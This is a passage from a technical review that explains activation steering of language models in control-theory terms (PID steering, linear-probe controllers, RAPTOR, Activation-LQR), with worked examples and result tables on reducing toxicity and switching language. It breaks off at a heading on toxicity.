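This is the steady-state error, and it is zero only if the disturbance is zero. A car's cruise control has the same problem if it opens the throttle in proportion to how far the car is below the set speed. On a long hill the car needs extra throttle all the time, but the controller supplies it only while the car is too slow, so the car settles below that speed.

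### The integral and derivative terms in a small example

PID Steering adds the two missing terms:

$$u_k = K_p r_k + K_i S_k + K_d D_k.$$

Here $S_k$ is the sum of the errors at earlier layers, $r_0$ through $r_{k-1}$, and $D_k$ is the change in the error since the previous layer. The integral term $K_i S_k$ can supply a push even when the current error is zero, which is what the car on the hill needs. The derivative term $K_d D_k$ weakens the push when the error is falling fast.

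Suppose the error is a single number that starts at 1, and every layer passes it on unchanged ($\bar{A} = 1$) and adds a disturbance of 0.2. The table gives the error before each layer's input, for $K_p = 1$ and, where they apply, $K_i = 0.5$ and $K_d = 0.2$. The derivative term is zero at layer 0.

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.40 | 1.60 | 1.80 | 2.00 | 2.20 | 2.40 |
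| P | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| PI | 1.00 | 0.20 | −0.30 | −0.40 | −0.25 | −0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| PID | 1.00 | 0.20 | −0.14 | −0.33 | −0.29 | −0.17 | −0.04 | 0.04 |

Proportional control removes the whole error at every layer, but the next layer adds 0.2 again, so the leftover error is no larger than what one layer adds. The integral term leaves the state slightly off target before each layer so that the disturbance carries it onto the target. At layer 2, however, the PI controller has added up errors of 1 and 0.2, so its input is −0.3 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.3, which pushes the already negative error down to −0.4. The large first error still dominates the sum, which needs several layers of negative error to shrink.

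Integral action usually causes overshoot like this, and here the derivative term reduces it from 0.40 to 0.33. For four layers, though, the PI controller's error is about as far from zero as under proportional control, or farther, so a network that ended at layer 4 would do better without the integral term.

The paper includes a proof that the derivative term never makes the first overshoot larger. The proof compares one step of the controllers with and without this term from the same state, although by then their different inputs have led to different states. In the example, the overshoot is 0.04 with $K_i = 0.2$, and adding $K_d = 0.1$ raises it to about 0.05. The derivative term makes the error fall more slowly, so more error builds up in the sum.

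### Which disturbances the integral term can cancel

A push added before a layer affects the next state only through that layer's Jacobian. The paper therefore splits the disturbance into a matched part, which lies in the range of $\bar{A}_k$ (the set of all changes that the mean Jacobian can produce), and an unmatched part perpendicular to it. The integral term can cancel only the matched part. For example, if $\bar{A}$ is a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0, the layer wipes out every change in the second coordinate. If the disturbance is (0.2, 0.1), the controller can cancel the 0.2, but the 0.1 comes back after every layer, whatever the controller adds.

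If the mean Jacobian is invertible, its range is the whole space, so there is no unmatched part. Cancelling a disturbance can still take a very large input if the layer nearly erases the relevant direction. The proof also contains a second remainder, which arises when the Jacobian or the disturbance changes from one layer to the next, because the accumulated sum then fits the earlier layers rather than the current one. Since the layers of a trained network all differ, this remainder may well matter more than the unmatched part.

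According to the paper, the error stays bounded under PI control if $q + MK_i < 1$, where M is an upper bound on the size of the mean Jacobians and q < 1 is an upper bound on the size of $(1-K_p)\bar{A}_k$. The proof has a sign error in the expansion of a determinant, and the condition isn't sufficient. If the layers reverse the error ($\bar{A} = -1$), with $K_p = 1$ and $K_i = 0.5$, the condition holds, but each new error is $0.5$ times the accumulated error, plus the disturbance, so the error grows without limit. Integral action needs layers that mostly preserve the direction of the error. Language models seem to have such layers, since earlier work cited in the paper found that the unsteered differences at different layers point in broadly similar directions.

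### Measuring each layer after steering the ones before it

The simplest way to get the vectors $r_k$ is to run the unsteered model once and record the difference in means at every layer. Vectors computed this way don't account for the effect of steering at earlier layers. If every layer passes a difference of 1 on unchanged, and there is no disturbance, the recorded difference is 1 at every layer. Adding the full vector at three layers then shifts the state by 3 instead of the required 1.

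Sequential estimation avoids counting the same difference repeatedly. It measures the difference at the first layer, adds the resulting vector to the stored examples without the desired behavior, runs them through that layer, and measures the difference that remains at the next. In the example just given, it adds 1 at the first layer and nothing afterwards. PID Steering can use either kind of measurement, but the integral term, which sums past errors, reflects what earlier steering failed to correct only if the measurement is sequential. Otherwise, it sums differences measured before any steering was applied.

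The team tested this on toxic language with 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence beginnings that models often continue with toxic text. The table shows the percentage of continuations that a classifier labeled toxic, the steered model's perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences, and its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. PID-AcT is Mean-AcT with the PID formula in place of the proportional one. Linear-AcT is related to Mean-AcT but rescales activations as well as shifting them.

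| Method | Gemma-2-2B: toxic % | Perplexity | MMLU % | Llama-3-8B: toxic % | Perplexity | MMLU % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 4.17 | 13.98 | 53.1 | 5.80 | 9.06 | 65.3 |
| Mean-AcT | 1.12 | 14.53 | 51.7 | 1.78 | 9.36 | 64.4 |
| Mean-AcT, sequential | 0.68 | 14.92 | 51.8 | 1.21 | 9.83 | 64.2 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.95 | 14.75 | 51.6 | 1.87 | 9.35 | 64.6 |
| Linear-AcT, sequential | 1.00 | 14.98 | 51.5 | 1.68 | 9.48 | 64.5 |
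| PID-AcT, sequential | 0.51 | 15.22 | 51.3 | 0.72 | 9.56 | 64.5 |

On Gemma, most of the improvement from ordinary Mean-AcT to PID-AcT came from sequential estimation, which lowered toxicity by 0.44 points. The integral and derivative terms lowered it by another 0.17, less than the reported spread of ±0.21 over ten runs. On Llama, the two changes contributed about equally, with sequential estimation lowering toxicity by 0.57 points and the added terms by 0.49. A language model used as a judge gave consistently higher toxicity scores than the classifier but ranked the three versions in the same order. Sequential estimation helped Linear-AcT less, and on Gemma the classifier scores showed no improvement.

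The TopoSteer experiments also recomputed vectors after each steered layer and found no consistent benefit from doing so. But they steered at most three layers, and a method can count the same difference more often when it steers more layers.

As in most comparisons of steering methods, the dose differs, because the integral term changes the size of the inputs as well as their timing. In the scalar example, the inputs at the first six layers have an energy of 1.20 under proportional control and 1.59 under PI control. The toxicity results don't show whether Mean-AcT with a larger coefficient would have matched PID-AcT. The perplexities don't settle this either, since PID-AcT's was higher than sequential Mean-AcT's on Gemma and lower on Llama.

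### Feedback without a measurement, and a steady state without enough steps

The PID Steering paper calls its method closed-loop, but Skifstad and colleagues object that it is effectively open-loop because the control signals are calculated offline. They are right about what happens during a run, since the feedback in sequential estimation comes only from the stored examples and PID-AcT adds the same vectors for every new prompt. PID Steering is therefore best understood as a way to design a fixed schedule of vectors. The error equation describes the average of the stored pairs, and that average error can be small even when individual prompts have large errors of opposite sign.

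The theory also predicts that the error vanishes as the number of layers approaches infinity, but a language model has only a few dozen. To show the limit, the team used a randomly initialized model with 150 layers. Under proportional control the error leveled off above zero. Under PI control it dipped far below zero before settling near it, and under PID control the dip was smaller. The team also plotted the error for a trained model, Qwen2.5-3B. Both plots show only the component of the error in the direction of the first layer's error, so a new error in another direction would not appear in them.

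The speed of the integral term depends on $K_i$, which must stay small for stability. For Gemma-2-2B with $K_p = 1$, the team calculated an upper limit of about 0.14, and toxicity stopped improving at around 0.05. If every layer passed a direction on unchanged, with a constant disturbance and no initial error, about 27% of the steady-state error would remain after the model's 26 layers at $K_i = 0.05$. The team acknowledges that finite depth is a problem and recommends a fast integral term with some derivative action to limit overshoot.

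Prokopiou, Vikatos and colleagues (2026) tried the layer-by-layer method on an even shallower network, a music generator with 12 sublayers, in *Closing the Loop*. They report that the integral term removed the residual error within those 12 steps, though steering pitch required a $K_i$ of 0.2. The effect on the music was slight, with an average pitch of 82.1 semitones under proportional control and 82.9 under PID at the same steering strength.

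Both difficulties ease when the controller works along the generated sequence. In their main experiment, Prokopiou and colleagues steered a single layer and adjusted the strength after every generated event. Their method acts on a sparse code that keeps only the 128 strongest features of the activations, so a weak push has no effect if the target features fall outside that set. The controller measures the target features at each step, and its integral term raises the strength until the code keeps them. For higher pitch, it settled at an average strength of 1.15, compared with 3.0 for fixed steering, and reached about the same pitch (72.7 and 72.3 semitones) with slightly less damage to musical quality. For longer notes, it did worse than fixed steering, with shorter notes (18.9 ticks against 22.2) and a higher damage score (8.45 against 2.84). A fixed strength of 1.0 gave 21.2 ticks and a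 score of 2.89, so a lower constant would have reduced the steering strength as much without a controller. These results come from one model and 40 samples per condition. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a similar controller for models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. It caps the steering strength at 20 because stronger interventions worsened the robot's task performance.

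### The 2026 rerun

Skifstad and colleagues reran PID-AcT as a baseline for their controller, which plans with the layers' Jacobians. They tuned every method for low toxicity and diverse wording. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations, averaged over five runs of 1,000 prompts.

| Model | Unsteered | Mean-AcT | Linear-AcT | PID-AcT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.40 | 0.18 | 3.10 | 1.50 |
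| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.40 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 | 0.72 | 1.04 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.26 | 0.78 | 1.20 | 0.96 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 | 3.64 | 0.78 | 3.52 |

PID-AcT reduced toxicity less than Mean-AcT on four of the six models, including Gemma-2-2B, where the original experiments had found the opposite. The two were practically equal on Llama-3-8B. Toxicity alone makes Mean-AcT look too good on two of the small models, where its text was poor. Its perplexity rose from about 9 to 32 on Llama-3.2-1B and to 23 on Qwen-2.5-3B, compared with about 13 for PID-AcT on both. PID-AcT also had lower perplexity on Gemma-2-2B (8.2 against 8.7). In this rerun, PID-AcT seems to degrade the text somewhat less than Mean-AcT, but it isn't consistently better at reducing toxicity. It did better than Linear-AcT on five models.

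On Qwen-2.5-14B, neither PID-AcT nor Mean-AcT reduced toxicity at all. When Skifstad and colleagues steered this model towards truthful answers, PID-AcT again had almost no effect. It left the combined score for truth and informativeness at 53.3%, against 53.2% without steering, while Mean-AcT reached 55.8%. PID-AcT also trailed Mean-AcT on Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B, and led on Llama-3.2-1B. (For Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, the published truth and informativeness scores of PID-AcT are identical, probably through a copying error.)

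The failure on Qwen-2.5-14B could come from the tuning or from the fixed vectors. Difference-in-means directions can work on this model. The Setpoint-PID variant uses them but measures the error during the run, and it cut toxicity to 0.60%.

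## The smallest correction at each layer: linear probes as sensors

A controller that measures during the run needs a sensor that turns a state of several thousand numbers into a reading of the trait. A linear probe can do this with little computation. *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees* (Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso) built a controller from one probe per layer, and *LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) developed it further under a new name, short for Linear Semantic Control. The user chooses a band of allowed readings. If a layer's reading falls outside the band, the controller adds the shortest vector that brings it back to the edge. Otherwise it adds nothing.

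### The shortest vector back into the band

The probe at layer k has a weight vector $\theta_k$ and an offset $b_k$, and its reading is

$$\hat{y}_k = \theta_k^\top x_k + b_k.$$

To train it, one runs labeled texts through the model, records the last token's state at layer k, and fits $\theta_k$ and $b_k$ so that the reading predicts the label. For a yes-or-no trait such as toxicity, a logistic function turns the reading into a probability. A limit of p on the probability is then a limit of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ on the reading, so the problem stays linear:

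$$\min_{u_k} \|u_k\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \beta_{\min} \le \theta_k^\top (x_k + u_k) + b_k \le \beta_{\max}.$$

Split any candidate $u_k$ into a part along $\theta_k$ and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part makes the vector longer without changing the reading, so the best vector has none, and $u_k = t\,\theta_k$ for some number t. This changes the reading by $t\|\theta_k\|^2$. The smallest t that suffices takes the reading exactly to the nearer limit, which gives

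$$u_k = \begin{cases} (\beta_{\max} - \hat{y}_k)\,\theta_k/\|\theta_k\|^2 & \text{if } \hat{y}_k > \beta_{\max},\\ (\beta_{\min} - \hat{y}_k)\,\theta_k/\|\theta_k\|^2 & \text{if } \hat{y}_k < \beta_{\min},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The allowed states fill a slab between two parallel planes, and the controller projects the state onto that slab. If the two limits are equal, the slab shrinks to a single plane and the control law becomes feedback with a setpoint.

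Suppose a state has two coordinates, the probe has $\theta = (3, 4)$ and $b = 0$, and the band runs from 0 to 10. The state (5, 5) has a reading of 35, which is 25 too high. Since $\|\theta\|^2 = 25$, the controller adds (−3, −4), and the new state (2, 1) has a reading of 10. The state (1, 1) has a reading of 7, which is within the band, so the controller adds nothing. The state (−1, −1) has a reading of −7, so the controller adds (0.84, 1.12) to raise it to 0. A constant steering vector of (−3, −4) would also correct the first state, but it would push the second out of the band and the third further below it.

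Cheng and Amo Alonso also consider the reverse problem of minimizing the probe's reading under a limit on the vector's length. The best vector then has the maximum length and points along $-\theta_k$ for every prompt. Ordinary steering with a constant coefficient is therefore also optimal, for a user who cares more about the vector's length than about where the state ends up.

### What the guarantee covers

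At every layer where the controller acts, the probe's reading after the correction lies exactly in the allowed band, whatever the prompt, because the formula is solved for a correction that puts it there. Cheng and colleagues originally described the method as guaranteed "in-probability" to avoid undesired meanings, but the formula alone can't guarantee that. A reading in the band indicates that a text is harmless only as reliably as the probe distinguishes harmless texts from harmful ones.

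Cheng and Amo Alonso prove that controlling the probe's reading also controls the text if, for every possible state, the probe's prediction equals the score of the text that the remaining layers produce. They acknowledge that this rarely holds in practice. Training can check the prediction only on states that the model reaches by itself, and the correction moves the model to other states, so even a probe that is perfect on the training states would not guarantee control of the text.

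In the two-dimensional example, suppose the naturally occurring states all have equal coordinates, (s, s), and the final score is $y = 4x_1 - 3x_2$. On these states the reading is 7s and the score is s, so the probe predicts the score without error. The correction from (5, 5) to (2, 1) lowers the reading from 35 to 10, but the score stays at 5. The correction has zero gain because it moves the state in a direction in which the natural examples never vary.

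### Steering language with one probe per layer

Cheng and Amo Alonso tested whether the method could reduce toxicity, reduce negative sentiment and switch from English to Spanish in Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. They trained the toxicity and sentiment probes on 80% of about 30,000 texts each, and the language probes on 80% of 2,010 sentences. On the remaining texts, probes at the middle layers were about 90% accurate for toxicity, just over 80% for sentiment and nearly 100% for language.

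Each test prompt was the first ten words of a text. For toxicity and sentiment, the prompts were harmless, but the unsteered model had continued half of them in a toxic or negative way. There were 160 to 186 toxicity prompts per model, 500 for sentiment and 200 for language. The controller acted at all layers after layer 8.

The readings landed in the chosen band in every setting, which the method guarantees. The outputs followed the band less closely. Lower limits on the reading produced fewer toxic or negative texts, but even the most extreme limits did not eliminate them. Only the choice of language could be controlled across its full range. The external classifiers that judged toxicity and sentiment had also labeled the probes' training texts, so any classifier mistakes would affect both the training and the test.

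The probe readings matched the generated text less well on unfamiliar prompts. A classifier put the average probability that Gemma's continuation was in Spanish at 0.91 for familiar prompts, 0.82 for poems, 0.61 for European Parliament proceedings and 0.29 for computer code. The formula still put each reading in the band, but Gemma often wrote French or Portuguese. The probes had learned only to tell Spanish from English, which may be why they did not prevent this. The averages for Llama and Mistral stayed near 0.99 on poems and proceedings but fell to 0.89 and 0.93, respectively, on code.

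A further test varied the layers at which the controller acts. The table gives the probability of Spanish, followed by the perplexity.

| Layers controlled | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.44 / 10.6 | 0.46 / 10.2 | 0.47 / 16.2 |
| Middle only | 0.78 / 9.0 | 0.46 / 11.1 | 0.57 / 8.6 |
| Last only | 0.40 / 8.6 | 0.45 / 10.6 | 0.42 / 7.8 |
| All before layer 8 | 0.80 / 14.1 | 0.46 / 10.7 | 0.76 / 19.5 |
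| All from layer 8 on | 0.99 / 11.0 | 0.92 / 10.6 | 0.99 / 11.8 |
| All | 0.99 / 21.5 | 0.96 / 10.4 | 0.98 / 41.8 |

If half of these prompts were already in Spanish, as in the main test, values around 0.45 mean the correction had almost no effect. In that case, the controller satisfied the probe at the last layer each time, but the models kept generating English.

Controlling many layers clearly worked better here than controlling one. A multiplied dose is a less likely explanation than it would be with constant vectors, because the later corrections would be zero if the first one persisted and the later probes agreed with it. The extra layers help because readings leave the band again, or because later probes detect something that earlier ones missed. The comparison doesn't show whether controlling one layer with a stricter limit, and so a larger push, could have worked as well.

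### RAPTOR: every probe satisfied

*RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) improved the sensor by using a logistic regression with a penalty on the squared length of $\theta_k$, with the penalty's strength tuned separately for each layer on held-out examples. Across six models and six sets of texts, this probe classified 86.6% of test examples correctly at the best layer, compared with 82.7% for a classifier based on the difference in means. However, the difference-in-means directions were more stable on average when the researchers removed a fifth of the training examples.

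For steering, they used a one-sided version of the projection law from earlier work. It adds the shortest vector along the probe's direction that raises the predicted probability to 99.99%, or lowers it to 0.01%, and adds nothing if the state already meets the target. They tested eight combinations of trait and direction, with a total of 12,160 pairs of layer and prompt, and the success rate was 100% for every combination.

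That figure mainly confirms the algebra. The lengths of the vectors are more informative about steering. The median was between 3.6 and 12.4, depending on the setting, but the longest reached 249. Part of this length comes from how the probe was trained. Halving $\theta_k$ and $b_k$ leaves every yes-or-no classification unchanged, but the controller then needs a longer vector to reach 99.99%. A stronger penalty shortens $\theta_k$, so it can lengthen the vector without visibly changing accuracy.

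The 99.99% also doesn't measure certainty. On hate speech, the probes were right only 74% to 79% of the time at the best layer, depending on the model. In one published example, Gao and colleagues steered a model towards hate, but it wrote, "Understanding diverse perspectives fosters a richer and more inclusive society." In other examples, the output changed as intended. When they steered a model away from truth, a correct sentence about the Eiffel Tower's construction became a claim that the tower is 330 feet taller when Paris isn't humid.

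Satisfying the probe doesn't guarantee a good output, so the RAPTOR paper also had a language model compare texts steered by its probe with texts steered by an earlier one, Gaussian Concept Subspace, without being told which method produced which. The test used 100 neutral prompts about movies, with three random seeds each, and both methods set the steering strength by the same rule. RAPTOR produced the intended sentiment more strongly, with comparable quality and naturalness. The comparison includes only cases where all outputs were valid, so it leaves out runs where steering broke the text. It shows that a better probe can give a better steering direction, which the perfect success rate could not show.

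### Robot policies

The gap between a probe's reading and the model's behavior is easier to measure in robots, because an observer can see which object a gripper picks up. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) applied the same control law to π0.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Their probe reads the average of all token vectors at a layer, and the controller adds the same correction to every token. They prove that this is the lowest-energy way to shift the average by a given amount.

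They compared the controller with prompt changes and with value vectors, an earlier method that overwrites activations to change how the robot moves. The table gives the percentage of runs with the preferred behavior. The wine bottle task was run in simulation, with 100 runs per method, and the other tasks were run on a real robot, with 50 runs per method.

| Preferred behavior | Unsteered | Prompt | Value vectors | Probe controller |
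|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp wine bottle at the base | 28 | 40 | 3 | 73 |
| Grasp coffee mug by the handle | 14 | 46 | 38 | 74 |
| Choose banana, not fork, for blender | 52 | 40 | 64 | 100 |
| Choose glass, not plastic, for oven | 48 | 62 | 94 | 100 |

The controller did best in all four tasks and added about 1% to the computing time. Still, about a quarter of the grasps were the wrong kind, even though the method guarantees that the readings stay in the band. Buurmeijer and colleagues state that this guarantee covers only the probe's output, not safety. They add that the type of grasp may not be recognizable early in a run, and that later corrections cannot undo a choice the robot has already made. Cheng and Amo Alonso found a similar problem with text, where a model that had started in English sometimes needed several tokens to switch to Spanish.

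The probes read the robot's present state better than its next action. Probes for the gripper's position explained 81% to 100% of the variance, while those for the movement commands did much worse, especially on data from real robots. A constraint on the commands themselves may not need a probe. Simply limiting the commanded motion worked well when the task was to keep an object below 10 centimeters or lift it above 20. Probes are more useful for properties such as the choice of object, which no single command expresses.

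### Each layer by itself

The projection is the shortest correction at its own layer, but the controller chooses it without accounting for how later layers will transform it. Amo Alonso and Pavone, who restate the control law as a sensor paired with an actuator, acknowledge that it is greedy. They name coordination across all layers and nonlinear probes as next steps.

Suppose, for example, that the state is a single number, 12, with an upper limit of 10 at two successive layers, and that the layer between the two measurements doubles whatever enters it. The greedy controller subtracts 2, the layer turns 10 into 20, and the controller has to subtract another 10, for an energy of 2² + 10² = 104. A controller that accounted for the doubling would subtract 5.6 at first and 2.8 afterwards, for an energy of 39.2. Both controllers stay within the limits, so the guarantee on the readings still holds.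 The objection is that the greedy controller disturbs the model more than it needs to, when the law was meant to keep that disturbance small.

Cheng and Amo Alonso start from this joint problem, minimizing the summed energy over all controlled layers. They abandon it because solving it would require gradients through the network on every forward pass, and the solution might still not be optimal, since the layers are strongly nonlinear. They also argue that exact optimality matters little because the energy is only a proxy for text quality. But their layer test suggests that the disturbance can matter, since controlling the early layers as well raised Mistral's perplexity from 11.8 to 41.8 without producing more Spanish. To avoid corrections like these, a controller needs at least an estimate of the layers' Jacobians.

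## Activation-LQR: planning the corrections for all layers together

Control engineers have a standard method for this kind of planning, the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which Rudolf Kalman described in 1960. For a linear system, it finds the inputs that minimize a weighted sum of squared errors and squared inputs over a whole run. Skifstad and colleagues adapted it to language models as Activation-LQR (A-LQR), which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Like the probe controller, A-LQR measures a trait at every layer during the run, but it uses the Jacobians of the later layers to choose each correction.

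### A setpoint for every layer

At each layer, A-LQR needs a direction to measure along and a value to aim for. It takes both from the difference in means. If $e_k$ is the mean state of the desired examples minus the mean state of the undesired ones, then

$$\mu_k = \|e_k\|, \qquad v_k = e_k/\mu_k, \qquad \beta_k^* = \lambda\mu_k.$$

The user chooses one number λ for the whole network. The distance $\mu_k$ between the two groups varies from layer to layer with the scale of the activations, so the same λ specifies a comparable change at every layer.

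The error is $\alpha_k = \beta_k^* - v_k^\top x_k$, and the nearest state with the target reading $\beta_k^*$ is $x_k + \alpha_k v_k$. As in the probe controller, $\alpha_k v_k$ is the shortest correction that reaches the target.

A setpoint with λ = 1 does not necessarily match a typical desired example. If the undesired examples have an average reading of −1 and the desired ones 2, then $\mu_k$, the difference between the averages, is 3, and λ = 1 sets the target reading to 3 rather than 2. The two would match only if the undesired examples averaged zero, so λ has to be chosen by experiment.

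### The cost and the backward recursion

Skifstad and colleagues linearize the network around the mean states $\bar{x}_k$ of the desired examples. They add the input after each layer, so a departure $\delta x_k = x_k - \bar{x}_k$ follows

$$\delta x_{k+1} \approx A_k\,\delta x_k + u_k.$$

The regulator then minimizes

$$J = \delta x_L^\top Q_L\,\delta x_L + \sum_{k=0}^{L-1}\left(\delta x_k^\top Q_k\,\delta x_k + u_k^\top R_k u_k\right).$$

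The matrices $Q_k$ set how heavily a departure is penalized at each layer, $Q_L$ does the same at the end, and $R_k$ sets how heavily steering is penalized. If every $R_k$ is the identity, the last term is the intervention energy. Larger $Q$ or smaller $R$ gives stronger steering.

The solution starts at the last layer, where only one choice remains. Given a departure $\delta x$ before that layer, the best input minimizes the final error cost plus the input cost. Setting the derivative to zero gives an input proportional to $\delta x$, and the resulting minimum is again a quadratic function of $\delta x$. The layer before it therefore faces the same kind of problem, with this new quadratic as the price of whatever it passes on. Repeating the step back to the first layer gives the Riccati recursion:

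$$S_L = Q_L, \qquad K_k = (S_{k+1}+R_k)^{-1}S_{k+1}A_k, \qquad S_k = Q_k + A_k^\top S_{k+1}(A_k - K_k).$$

The least possible cost from layer k onward is $\delta x_k^\top S_k\,\delta x_k$. The best input is $u_k = -K_k\,\delta x_k$, where $K_k$ is the feedback matrix. Both $S_k$ and $K_k$ depend on the later layers only through $S_{k+1}$.

### An early correction in a two-layer network

Suppose the state is one number with an error of 4. The first layer passes the error on unchanged, the second doubles it, and all the weights are 1. Working backward from $S_2 = 1$, we get $K_1 = \tfrac{1}{1+1}\cdot 2 = 1$. Then $S_1 = 1 + 2\cdot 1\cdot(2-1) = 3$, and $K_0 = \tfrac{3}{3+1}\cdot 1 = 0.75$.

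The controller adds −3 after the first layer, which leaves an error of 1. The second layer doubles this to 2, the controller adds −1, and the final error is 1. The LQR objective is the sum of the squares of the two inputs and the two remaining errors, which is 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12.

A controller that weighs each input only against the error right after it would halve the error each time. It would add −2, leaving 2, then add −2 to the doubled error of 4, leaving 2 again, at a cost of 16. The planned controller makes a larger first correction because the error takes less input to remove before it doubles. If the second layer erased errors instead of doubling them, $S_1$ would be 1 and the planned first input would also be −2.

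If the user tunes it well, the simpler controller can do most of what the plan does in a system this short and simple. When it removes about 65% of the error at each layer, it also ends with an error of 1 and uses an energy of 10.03, compared with 10 for the plan. Its error between the layers is higher, at 1.41 instead of 1.

### The control law

The standard regulator would feed back the whole departure from the mean run, which is not what a user of steering wants. A prompt about cooking differs from the average harmless text in many ways that have nothing to do with toxicity, and correcting them all would pull every text toward the average. A-LQR therefore puts only the error in the trait, $-\alpha_k v_k$, in place of $\delta x_k$:

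$$u_k = (\beta_k^* - v_k^\top x_k)\,K_k v_k.$$

The controller measures the error along $v_k$ but applies the correction along $K_k v_k$, the direction that best counters the error after the layer has transformed it. The size of the correction depends on the current state, so this is closed-loop control across the layers.

This substitution weakens the claim to optimality. The recursion assumes that the controller will measure and correct the whole departure at the next layer, but A-LQR measures only the part along $v_{k+1}$. The setpoints also may not form a path that the layers would follow without steering, so a state that meets its setpoint at one layer can miss it at the next. The plan accounts for how the present error will grow or shrink, but the controller can correct new errors only after it measures them.

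Since $K_k$ and $v_k$ do not change during generation, the product $K_k v_k$ is one fixed vector per layer. Skifstad and colleagues keep the full matrices in memory, which takes 2.0 GB for Llama-3-8B on top of the model's 9.6 GB. Storing only the products would take less than a megabyte for a single trait. A-LQR slowed the model from 47 to 34 tokens per second. A controller without feedback matrices was about as slow, so the matrices are probably not the main cause of the slowdown.

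### One set of Jacobians for every prompt

Computing the Jacobians of a large model takes too much time and memory to repeat for every token. A-LQR computes them once, at the mean desired states, and uses the resulting $K_k$ for all prompts. This relies on each layer responding almost linearly to the pushes it receives, and on its Jacobian being similar from one prompt to another.

Several measurements support the first for small pushes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compares layers' true responses with the predictions from 46 randomly selected Jacobians, and finds an error of about 5% for pushes scaled by a factor of up to 0.1. *Transformer Field Theory* (2026) reports that departures from linearity, and from additivity when two pushes are combined, stayed mostly below 20% over the range it tested. This range may be narrower than steering needs. The LessWrong post *A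 direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive* derives a radius beyond which linearity is no longer guaranteed, and at one of its steering strengths the linearity test failed on 92% of inputs in the median case.

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* constructs a matrix that reproduces the model's output almost exactly, but only for a single input. Because the construction alters how the gradients are computed, the matrix does not directly show how the output would respond to a push.

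Skifstad and colleagues concentrate on similarity between prompts. They break each Jacobian W into $U\Sigma V^\top$, its singular value decomposition. The columns of V are input directions, Σ holds the factors by which the layer stretches them, and the columns of U are the output directions to which it sends them. With only the m largest factors kept, the similarity of two Jacobians W and X is

$$\mathrm{sim}_m(W,X) = \frac{\left\|(U_W\Sigma_W)^\top U_X\Sigma_X\right\|_*}{\|\Sigma_W\|_F\,\|\Sigma_X\|_F},$$

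where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score is 0 if the strongest output directions of the two Jacobians are all perpendicular, and 1 if they and their stretching factors match.

Pairwise comparisons of 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B showed similarities of up to about 0.8 in the early and late layers for unrelated prompts, with lower values in the middle layers. For prompts about a single concept, clouds, the similarity was more even across layers and was around 0.5 in the middle ones. Random matrices scored lower. Jacobians from different kinds of text (program code, Japanese text and adversarial prompts) were less similar than Jacobians from the same kind, but still noticeably similar.

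The score does not depend on V, so a layer that passes every departure on unchanged and a layer that reverses every departure have a similarity of 1, though they need opposite corrections. The residual stream makes a complete reversal unlikely, but a high score alone does not show that one $K_k$ suits both prompts. Hong, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control*, used a stricter measure on a video generator. For 20 prompts, they subtracted whole Jacobians from each other in a reduced space and found much smaller differences than between random matrices.

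### The tracking bound

Skifstad and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the steered run can stray from the mean run. Let $\hat{A}_k = A_k - K_k$ be the effect of a layer and its correction together, and let $\hat\Phi_{k,j} = \hat{A}_{k-1}\cdots\hat{A}_j$ carry an error from layer j to layer k. Then

$$\|\delta x_k\| \le \|\hat\Phi_{k,0}\|\,\|\delta x_0\| + \sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\|\hat\Phi_{k,i+1}\|\left(\|\varepsilon_i\| + \tfrac{h_i}{2}\|\delta x_i\|^2\right).$$

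The first term is what remains of the initial error. The sum adds two new errors at every layer. One, $\varepsilon_i$, arises because a nonlinear layer does not turn the average input into the average output, so the mean states are not a real run of the model. The other comes from the curvature that the Jacobian leaves out, and it grows with the square of the departure at a rate limited by $h_i$.

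In the two-layer example, $\hat{A}_0 = 0.25$ and $\hat{A}_1 = 1$, so the initial error of 4 shrinks to 1. If each layer's response differed from the linear prediction by at most 0.1, the final error would be at most 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2. If the corrected layers amplified errors instead, the bound would grow with depth.

The theorem assumes smooth layers, departures small enough for the curvature limit to hold, and feedback $u_k = -K_k\,\delta x_k$ that corrects the whole departure. A-LQR corrects only the part in the trait direction, so the matrix $A_k - K_k$ does not describe what happens to the rest of the departure. A corollary limits the error in the trait reading, but its proof assumes that the mean run lies exactly on the setpoints, which averaging the desired examples does not ensure.

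To test the bound, Skifstad and colleagues estimated $h_i$ from sampled runs in which the controller followed a complete reference run. In ten runs on Gemma-2-2B, the error stayed below the bound at every layer. With Japanese or adversarial prompts, the bound became looser, while the actual error remained stable. Because $h_i$ is estimated from samples, the bound isn't guaranteed to hold for a new prompt, so it is more useful for showing which errors matter than for guaranteeing safety.

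### Toxicity

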